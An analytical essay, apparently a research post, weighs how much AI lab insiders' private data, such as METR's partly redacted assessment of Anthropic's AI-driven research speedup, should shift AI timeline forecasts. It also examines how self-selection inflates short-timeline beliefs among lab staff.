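The missing evidence may also be less conclusive than an outsider would imagine. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. dprkay points out that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. So at least some insiders preferred explanations that would lend less support to a short timeline.

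METR saw the redacted evidence before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions should not have biased them. But the redactions could easily mislead a reader who tries to repeat the analysis, because Anthropic chose what to leave in.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish operations, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. This is evidence against Buck's view that labs have few important secrets left, but only slight evidence, because a company about to sell shares would probably guard less valuable information too.

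### What Anthropic said in August, in public and in private

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

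The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's private estimate, but it left out how close the estimated speedup was to two, so a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. According to Benzinga (2026), the public version did include a warning that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

This number mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that progress be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those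 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already done so. The AECI isn't precise enough to show whether it has, because a value of two is well inside METR's confidence interval.

An employee who read the private report in mid-August knew that Anthropic's best estimate of the speedup was close to two. The public learned this less than three months later, on 5 November. The employee's advantage therefore lasted about as long as the 2.5 months in Buck's crystal-ball estimate. Some of the information was public even sooner. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, already gave a speedup of at least 1.5.

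### How much outside forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project had published detailed forecasts in August, so readers can see how much its members changed their minds. For the August dates below, Lifland and colleagues assumed that labs would move as fast as the technology allowed. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Automated Coder, median in August | Automated Coder, 10th to 90th percentile in August | Superhuman AI researcher, forecast in November |
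|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | Likely in 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | Likely in 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland now expected a superhuman AI researcher at least two years before his August median for the Automated Coder. Because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone, his forecast changed by more than the gap between those dates. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called METR's assessment the biggest reason for the revision.

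METR first estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.74 (2 to the power 0.8) that METR's figures give if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and 2.4 if it is three times as fast. METR said it would not be surprised by either.

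Lifland and colleagues then compared the 1.7 with their own model, which simulates many possible futures. Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 times in May. The February figure is fragile because it comes from a small, extreme group of runs from a model that had just made a poor prediction.

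Two simpler methods gave later dates. The forecasters extended Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI had automated, and got a date of late 2027. Extending workers' own estimates of their uplift from AI gave mid-2028. Neither method uses METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the speedup, so Lifland and Halstead would have had grounds to shorten their timelines without it. But both methods depend on reports from people using the AI, and METR's assessment was supposed to help outsiders check those reports.

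The forecasters published their revision five days after METR's assessment and warned that the revision might contain errors. They reached no firm conclusion about why their August model had been so far off. Because the public can't see METR's reasons for crediting AI, the forecasters were relying on METR's judgement for the most important number. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real but accepts that the public information alone could suggest a smaller one.

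### What a doubling implies about researchers

To check whether AI could have caused the speedup, Cotra suggests working out how much AI would have had to raise researchers' productivity.

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on how good the lab's methods are. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
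2. Improving the methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in researchers' work. The researchers would therefore have to be about four to nine times as productive.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so they need to become even more productive to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that they are now about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

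Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which agrees well with this. But in August, Kokotajlo cited a private estimate by Greenblatt of only 1.7 for all AI research work. Uplift may have grown greatly in a few months. If it has not, either AI caused much less of the speedup than METR thinks or Cotra's formula sets the required uplift too high. A true uplift of four would barely double progress, even before new ideas became harder to find.

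After reading the assessment, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) became much more confident of short timelines, but only moderately more confident that AI research would keep accelerating once AI fully automated it. A doubling without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute severely limits the effect of extra research work. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always considered the more plausible version of that view.

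Mowshowitz, by contrast, barely changed his mind, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that progress was speeding up. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's surprise may be the most useful result for deciding whether to trust insiders. Its staff were sceptical of a large speedup but moved towards the insiders' view after seeing Anthropic's data. That is evidence that the data itself supports faster progress, although people who study dangerous AI for a living may find such data more persuasive than an economist would.

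### A late reasoning speedup

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration had little to do with AI doing research. It attributes the near-doubling of ECI growth in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, to OpenAI, which sped up and took the lead. Anthropic's growth did not speed up that year. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI.

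Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when Anthropic could have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors influenced progress in late 2025. In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported an uplift of about 1.25 that autumn, far too little to double the company's progress.

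It is less convincing as an explanation of 2026. The faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss since April, counting unreleased models, cannot have come from reasoning training. Anthropic had also begun to benefit from training after pretraining well before its trend changed, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AECI score showed in early 2025. nostalgebraist could answer that this training was still small-scale, and outsiders lack the compute figures to check.

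It is also hard to confirm that OpenAI sped up only once. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 by just under one ECI point a month. But Epoch AI gives the more expensive Pro versions scores of 150.29 in October 2025 and 161.71 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.75 points a month. If the Pro scores are the better measure, OpenAI may have sped up again at about the same time as Anthropic, which a delay specific to Anthropic would not explain. Each score has an uncertainty range several points wide, so the public index isn't precise enough to show whether OpenAI sped up once or twice.

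Timelines could still be short even if nostalgebraist is right. Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and found that a superhuman AI researcher would still probably arrive by the end of 2027. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the speedup should conclude that progress has become easier for some other reason. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore counts more against the claim that progress will keep accelerating than against the claim that it is already fast.

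### A single jump from a larger model

Other critics wonder whether the pace changed at all. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, and one large jump can make a trend line look steeper. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If the model's size explained the jump, progress might slow again once compute returned to its usual trend.

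dprkay tested this by having Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A line that jumps at Mythos Preview fits the scores quite well, but only if progress is also faster afterwards, at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Waiting ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raises this to 1.69. With Mythos models left out, the Opus models alone improve by almost 35 points a year. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the newer Opus models partly on Mythos outputs, which would let them catch up quickly, but doubts that this explains everything.

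According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could still support an argument for one jump with no change of pace, but the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of these scores raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay thinks two of the unreleased models are versions of the same pretrained models as public ones, so the unreleased models may be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

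The argument that there was only a single jump therefore fails, but a jump followed by a smaller speedup remains plausible. dprkay guesses that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, but that for much of 2026 the speedup was closer to 1.5 times. In the example where an ability is 20 points away, a speedup of 1.65 instead of 1.9 would delay it by little more than a month.

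METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, which is evidence against the larger-model explanation. But dprkay suggests both could be true if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-term trend predicted and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Anthropic's staff could check this by looking up how much compute each model used.

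## Which disagreements about timelines private data can settle

If Anthropic published everything it redacted from METR's assessment, some arguments about timelines would end quickly, but others would continue mostly unchanged. Lab data can largely settle how good the next model is and how fast AI is improving now, and partly settle how much AI helps with research. It helps little in estimating how far away a milestone is, or in predicting how governments, suppliers and customers will react as AI gets closer to it.

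### What a lab can measure directly

Employees can find out how good the next model is by testing it, and can do so more thoroughly than customers could. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If so, staff may see abilities that outsiders would miss even after release.

The current speed of progress is harder to measure. Using public data, Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate because several curves fitted each of the accelerating measures well. A lab can add the scores of unreleased models and knows exactly when it finished each one. Even so, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup had a wide range.

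It is even harder to tell how much of a speedup comes from AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list data that labs could publish to help, including how fast training methods are improving, how labs divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI models for research. A lab's accounts could supply the spending figures, but someone would have to judge who deserves credit for an advance when a researcher chose the question and Claude found the answer.

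Staff surveys don't solve this problem. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind its fourfold productivity figure, how long people spent answering, and what senior staff such as Kaplan thought the true speedup was. These details would help outsiders judge how much to trust the figure, but they would not make the answers more accurate.

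Lab data can also partly settle whether better benchmark scores lead to better results on messy real work. METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A lab can run the same check on its own code, because it knows which AI-written changes its engineers accepted, rewrote or later removed.

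But this evidence comes mostly from software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could improve much faster than broad ones. A lab would see progress in narrow capabilities clearly in its own research. It also sees what customers ask its models to do, but it usually can't tell whether the resulting contract or business plan was any good.

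### Davidson's three-stage loop

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, breaks the process by which AI speeds up its own development into three stages:

1. More capable AI does more research labour.
2. More research labour increases the lab's total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

METR's assessment gave Davidson some evidence about each stage. Anthropic's models had recently gained as much on the capabilities index as they would have in about two years at the old rate. That gain seems to have added much more research labour than he would have expected, so he now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had thought. The estimate of labour is the weak point, because estimates of uplift range from 1.7 to about 12.

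The evidence about the link from labour to total effort is weaker. If AI labour was the main cause of Anthropic's doubling, the doubling is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster. It can't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a compute shortage limits the speedup only once progress is several times faster than today.

Davidson also weakened this point. In his first version, on 12 November, he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme view, and noted that METR was guessing when it attributed most of the doubling to AI. The data had not changed, so the difference came from how much weight he gave to METR's guess, the basis for which Anthropic had redacted.

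Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers would not find them without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models, but 2.5 a year at the frontier. A lab could check this by testing the same improvements in models of several sizes. If most worked only in the largest models, a huge increase in AI labour would achieve much less without more compute.

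Davidson's conclusion about the third stage, the link from research effort to capability, depends on what caused the speedup. If AI labour caused nearly all of it, the data gives little reason to think that each unit of research effort produces more progress than before. Someone who doubts AI's contribution should instead raise their estimate of progress per unit of effort, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. Anthropic could check its own records for changes in hiring and compute.

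### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Many short timelines assume that AI will keep speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of compute. To test for it, they multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another:

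(algorithmic efficiency per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a lab needs to reach a given level of ability. The middle term covers Davidson's first two stages, and the other two terms make up his third. Using public data, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the product would exceed 1 if each extra point on the ECI made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared at 9 percent, though they think it has been rising.

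A loop below this threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose researchers would gain one point a month without AI's help, and each point gained helps them find another half point. That half point leads to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of two points. The pace of progress eventually doubles and then stops rising. If each point instead led to 1.1 more, every round would be bigger than the last. Early on, the pace could double in either case. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a formal model: a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop.

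Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues in detail in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop is too weak by a factor of five to ten. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his main reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

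Later evidence has undercut that last reason. Naam published his essay in September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss figures. His argument about cost has held up better. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted in November that progress had accelerated, but found that each further unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

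Naam's factor of five to ten is much less certain. He cites a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15/9). Part of the uncertainty comes from the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process grows 3.5-fold a year and another that it grows 10-fold. With everything else in their formula unchanged, the higher figure makes the return on research effort almost twice as large. Labs could narrow this range considerably because they know how much compute each of their recent models used.

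The best reply to Naam is that AI labour may be growing fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns. Cotra inferred a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity from Anthropic's doubling, and that estimate already allows for scarce compute and for ideas getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that both fields have checkable answers and reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas.

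Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. It is also compatible with a loop that falls short of the threshold. If researchers became ten times as productive while Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points, the average gain was roughly 8 percent a point, well below the 15 percent threshold. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's index is not identical to the ECI. But the gain per point could have risen recently. If productivity rose 2.5-fold over the first 19 points and fourfold over the last ten, the recent gain would be about 15 percent a point. Anthropic's staff could check for this if they had reliable uplift estimates for each model.

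Patel's comparison with mathematics fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but a lab may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and compute.

Naam may therefore be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but this is not a strong argument against short timelines. Davidson points out that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. A lab could also build a superhuman AI researcher before the loop became self-sustaining.

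### What lab records leave out

No lab knows how far away a milestone is in the way it knows its latest benchmark scores. Nobody knows at what pretraining loss or capability index score a model becomes a superhuman AI researcher. Staff can list the research tasks at which people still beat AI. That list helps most when it is short, because with a long list nobody knows how hard the last few tasks will be or whether some are missing.

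A lab also can't easily tell whether ideas will get harder to find as it approaches a milestone. AI might improve one part of training very quickly while another part limits overall progress. If two necessary processes each use half of a lab's training compute, eliminating the compute used by one would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress like this a growth spurt. A lab can see which parts of training AI has improved so far, but not whether AI will soon start improving the rest.

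Some important causes of delay lie outside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could limit the growth of compute, and that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even after the technical problems are solved. An employee may know that a lab plans to delay its next model, but she doesn't know how a government will respond to the first large wave of job losses, or how long hospitals and law firms will take to change how they work. These questions matter most for milestones defined by AI's use in the economy, and much less for a system that a lab builds for itself.

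### Known speed and unknown distance

A simple formula shows how much an insider gains from knowing the current speed of progress:

time = distance / speed

Suppose a milestone is about 60 points away on a capabilities index and models gain about 20 points a year. The central forecast is three years, but the distance and the speed are both uncertain. Say the distance is uncertain by a factor of 4, meaning it has about a two-in-three chance of being between a quarter of the estimate and four times the estimate, and the speed is uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

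Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, log(time) = log(distance) − log(speed). If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the spread in arrival time, measured as the standard deviation of log(time), is √((ln 4)² + (ln 1.5)²), or about 1.44. An insider who learns the speed exactly removes the second term, which reduces the spread by only 4 percent, to ln 4, or about 1.39. If the distance is also uncertain by only a factor of 1.5, learning the speed reduces the spread by 29 percent.

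| Uncertainty in distance | Likely range before learning the speed | Likely range after, if the speed is 20 points a year | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 0.7 to 12.7 years | 0.75 to 12 years | 4 percent |
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.7 to 5.3 years | 2 to 4.5 years | 29 percent |

Learning the exact distance would help far more when distance is the main unknown. In the first row, learning it would reduce the spread by 72 percent.

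Knowing the speed of progress can still change a forecast's central estimate. If the insider finds that models are gaining 30 points a year instead of 20, her central estimate should fall from three years to two. But her likely range still runs from six months to eight years, because the distance to the milestone is uncertain by a factor of 4 in either direction. She has good reason to expect the milestone sooner than an outsider does, but not to be much more confident about when it will arrive.

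The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant. If it starts at 20 points a year but doubles every year, models cover the 60 points in about 1.6 years instead of three. To tell which forecast is right, an insider needs to know why progress sped up, even if she can measure today's speed perfectly.

### When private data matters most

An insider's lead matters more when the milestone is close, and more still when reaching it depends on work the lab already does. An employee who wants to know when AI will replace her lab's software engineers can watch it attempt their work every day, so she learns how far it is from replacing them as well as how fast it is improving. She can't watch AI attempt the work of accountants and lawyers in the same way.

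Whether private data can settle a disagreement also depends on why people disagree. If an outsider expects AGI in 2050 because she thinks AI barely helps researchers, Anthropic's full records could move her forecast by many years. But those records may give her little reason to change her mind if she chose 2050 because she expects progress to stall just short of human-level judgement.

| Crux | Relevant private data | How far it would move a forecast |
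|---|---|---|
| How good is the next model? | Tests of unreleased models | Usually by months, but more if the milestone is close |
| How fast is progress now? | Dated scores for all models, including unreleased ones | Possibly by years, though a wide range may remain |
| How much does AI speed up research? | Research spending, uplift estimates, records of who made each advance | Possibly by years, if the lab can separate AI's effect from other causes |
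| Do benchmark gains carry over to messy work? | Which AI-written changes engineers accept, rewrite or remove | A lot for automated AI research, much less for AGI across the economy |
| Does experiment compute limit extra research labour? | Whether teams with more AI help but no more chips make faster progress | Perhaps by a year or two for nearby milestones, less for distant ones |
| How far away is the milestone? | Research tasks at which people still beat AI | Very little, unless few such tasks remain |
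| Will ideas get harder to find near the milestone? | Which parts of training AI has improved, and how much room is left | A little |
| How will politics, supply chains and adoption respond? | The lab's own release plans and supplier contracts | By months at most in the near term, and hardly at all beyond that |

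## How believers in short timelines select themselves into the labs

Many lab employees have short timelines for AGI as well as for milestones inside their own companies, even though private data is a poor guide to how far away AGI is. They may have had those timelines before they joined, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason than a sceptic to work at a company trying to build it. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what members learn inside.

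### How a lab can fill with believers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI soon. Thirty percent of these believers join a frontier lab, and so do 5 percent of the other 800. The lab then has 60 believers and 40 others, so 60 percent of its researchers expect AGI soon, compared with about 16 percent (140 of 900) of those outside. This gap comes entirely from who joined the lab, since nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

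The same calculation works for any group if it uses odds:

odds inside the lab = odds in the whole field × (share of believers who join / share of others who join)

In the example, the field has one believer for every four nonbelievers. Believers are six times as likely to join a lab, so the labs have six believers for every four nonbelievers.

At a real lab, selection might have to be stronger than in the example. Sacher and colleagues found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff and 39 percent of US adults think AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Selection from the general population could explain the whole gap only if believers were about 16 times as likely as others to join. But Anthropic hires mostly from a much narrower group. Nobody knows what share of that group already held this view, but if it was 63 percent, the example's sixfold difference would be enough.

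Believers can become overrepresented when people join a lab and again at later stages. A manager may prefer candidates who share the company's goals, and sceptics may tire of working towards something they don't expect to happen. Suppose 80 percent of the believers and 50 percent of the others stay for several years. Suppose also that the lab promotes 25 percent of the remaining believers and 10 percent of the remaining others, and that 75 percent of the senior believers and 50 percent of the other senior staff talk publicly about timelines.

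| Group | Believers | Others | Share who expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 200 | 800 | 20 percent |
| Join the lab | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| Stay for several years | 48 | 20 | 71 percent |
| Reach a senior job | 12 | 2 | 86 percent |
| Talk publicly about timelines | 9 | 1 | 90 percent |

A journalist who interviewed the ten people left after this selection would find that nine expected AGI soon, though four out of five researchers in the field did not. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains the final step, in which people choose whether to publish a prediction, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. If several people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the rest may not.

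These rates are invented, and some of the steps could instead lower the share of believers in the labs. A believer who is frightened by short timelines might resign in protest or leave to start a rival company.

### Evidence from founders and surveys

The founders of the best-known labs were believers. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who argued in December 2024 that people should stop deferring to industry insiders, trace OpenAI's creation to high hopes for reinforcement learning after its successes in video games. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws before they helped found Anthropic. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would have had little reason to start either company. But the founders' motives don't explain why an engineer joined five years later.

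The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest why believers might leave academia for the labs. Lab researchers described a workplace where managers encourage discussion of AI that improves itself. A PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Universities may therefore lose believers to the labs and discourage those who stay from speaking up, which would make outsiders look more sceptical than the field is.

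The interviews are better evidence of how selection might work than of how common it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven current lab researchers, four former ones and nine academics. They found some participants through recommendations and others through their publications on AI that improves itself.

One comparison in the interviews suggests that working on advanced models isn't enough to produce short timelines. Participants who knew the Chinese AI research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. A professor from China described the country's AI companies as focused on applications and making money. Staff at those companies also watch models improve from the inside, so a company's mission may influence its staff's timelines as much as what they see at work. However,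 these were second-hand impressions from 2025, and the Chinese companies' models were behind the American ones.

Older predictions are useful here because researchers probably had far fewer important secrets when they made them. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, compares published predictions by people working on AGI with those by other AI researchers. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner. AI Impacts thought selection explained part of this gap, and that the effect of selection was unlikely to be larger than the gap itself. The effect could be larger if expertise made AGI researchers more cautious, because selection would then have had to offset their caution as well as produce the gap.

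AI Impacts also argued that most of the resulting bias should be in the smaller group. In the 1,000-researcher example, selection raises the share of believers from 20 to 60 percent inside the lab but lowers it only from 20 to 16 percent outside.

People also select themselves into surveys. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that AGI researchers were the group most eager to complete a previous survey of experts, and that they typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Only 29 of the 170 people who answered were among the 100 most-cited researchers in AI.

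*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and checked whether some kinds of people were more likely to respond. The sample gives a reasonable picture of the people labs might hire, but it doesn't show which of them the labs attract.

The strongest survey evidence against a large gap comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. If people working in the AI industry had much shorter timelines, more differences should have appeared.

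But most of the industry group did not work at frontier labs. The Forecasting Research Institute says 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly designs chips. If 60 percent of those 20 expected AGI soon, compared with 20 percent of everyone else on the panel, the share in the whole industry group would be only 31 percent. A simple comparison with another group of 76 would fail to detect the difference between 31 and 20 percent about two times in three.

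Industry professionals were also hard to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 on the researchers' list took part, compared with 61 of 719 computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues adjusted their results for observable characteristics, but they could not know the timelines of people who never replied. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average, so its 27 industry respondents may have been unusual too.

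The panel differed much more from the heads of the labs. Its average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In January 2025, Amodei had predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Selection through promotion and publicity would produce a gap like this, but so would the extra information company leaders see.

### Selected because they were right

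Self-selection doesn't necessarily make a group wrong. Some people may have joined a lab because they understood earlier than their colleagues how capable larger models could become. Murphy and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT, significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025. Anyone who left a university at that time because they expected faster progress than their colleagues did probably had the more accurate forecast.

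In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 percent or less. Those who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January of that year, he had said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Experts who gave low estimates mostly did not mention his statement, and a few dismissed what companies say about themselves.

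In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but a rival solved it first. The case is therefore better evidence for his general view of how fast AI was improving than for his private knowledge of DeepMind's project.

People who are always optimistic about AI also look right when progress is fast, so whether someone doubted a method that failed is a better test of their judgement. Suppose half of a lab's early believers understood scaling well, while the other half tended to expect any promising AI method to work. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second had doubted the failed method beforehand, four out of five doubters would have understood scaling well. OpenAI's early work on games could be such a test. Narayanan and colleagues say that those methods did not carry over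 beyond narrow areas such as games, although reinforcement learning later became central to reasoning models. An early employee who expected game-playing agents to lead directly to AGI may have been right that progress would be fast but wrong about how it would happen.

A lab's early record also shouldn't count in favour of everyone who works there now. If a lab doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only one in eight employees was there three years ago. Someone who joined in 2025 had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, as had people outside the labs. Their belief in rapid progress is much weaker evidence of good judgement than the same belief in 2020.

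If early believers correctly predicted that larger models would keep improving, that is a reason to listen when they say improvement will continue. It is a weaker reason to accept their date for AGI, which also depends on how much improvement AGI requires. The best test would compare what individual employees predicted before joining with what happened, then examine their current predictions separately. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the staff of a frontier lab.

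### How to tell selection from learning

Private evidence alone could also produce a lab in which 60 percent of researchers expect AGI soon. Suppose believers and others are equally likely to join, so that 20 of 100 recruits start out as believers. Evidence they see inside the lab then persuades half of the remaining 80. A survey of current staff would give the same result as in the first example, but other comparisons would give different results.

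| People asked | Share who expect AGI soon if only selection matters | Share if only learning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits on their first day | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| The same recruits a year later | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| People who joined for unrelated reasons, a year later | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| People who left for unrelated reasons | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Randomly chosen outsiders after temporary access | 20 percent | 60 percent |

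A real lab would probably fall somewhere between the two. If 45 percent of recruits expected AGI soon on their first day and 60 percent did a year later, selection would explain 25 points of the 40-point difference from the field. Private evidence would explain at most the other 15, because recruits also read public news during that year and their new colleagues may influence them. They may also underestimate how long their own project will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers this habit, known as the planning fallacy, as another explanation for short timelines.

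Researchers could control for the effect of public news by asking the same questions of people who stayed outside the labs. The Forecasting Research Institute showed that this is practical when it surveyed 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. On a scale that goes up to 10, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Recruits' views would have to change more than those of comparable outsiders before anyone could attribute the difference to private evidence.

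The panel may be too small to answer the question. If one in 20 of those 264 people joined a frontier lab each year, there would be only about 13 recruits a year to study. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey that also went back to researchers who had answered a previous one, but no published study seems to have followed people from before they joined a frontier lab until after. The labs could collect this information themselves, though an outsider should keep the answers confidential, because applicants might otherwise say what they think an employer wants to hear.

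People who join a lab for reasons unrelated to AGI would make a particularly good comparison. For example, engineers can become insiders when a lab buys their start-up, without having chosen to work on AGI. If their timelines shortened as much as those of other recruits, selection could not be the whole explanation. There appears to be no published data on such people either.

People who leave are less useful for this purpose, as the table shows, because they would keep their beliefs whether they had brought them to the lab or acquired them there. But they can help show whether insiders' views depend on still working at a lab. The four former lab researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research, while current staff mostly thought there was. Sceptics may be more likely to leave, or people may become more sceptical after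 leaving, but four people are too few to tell.

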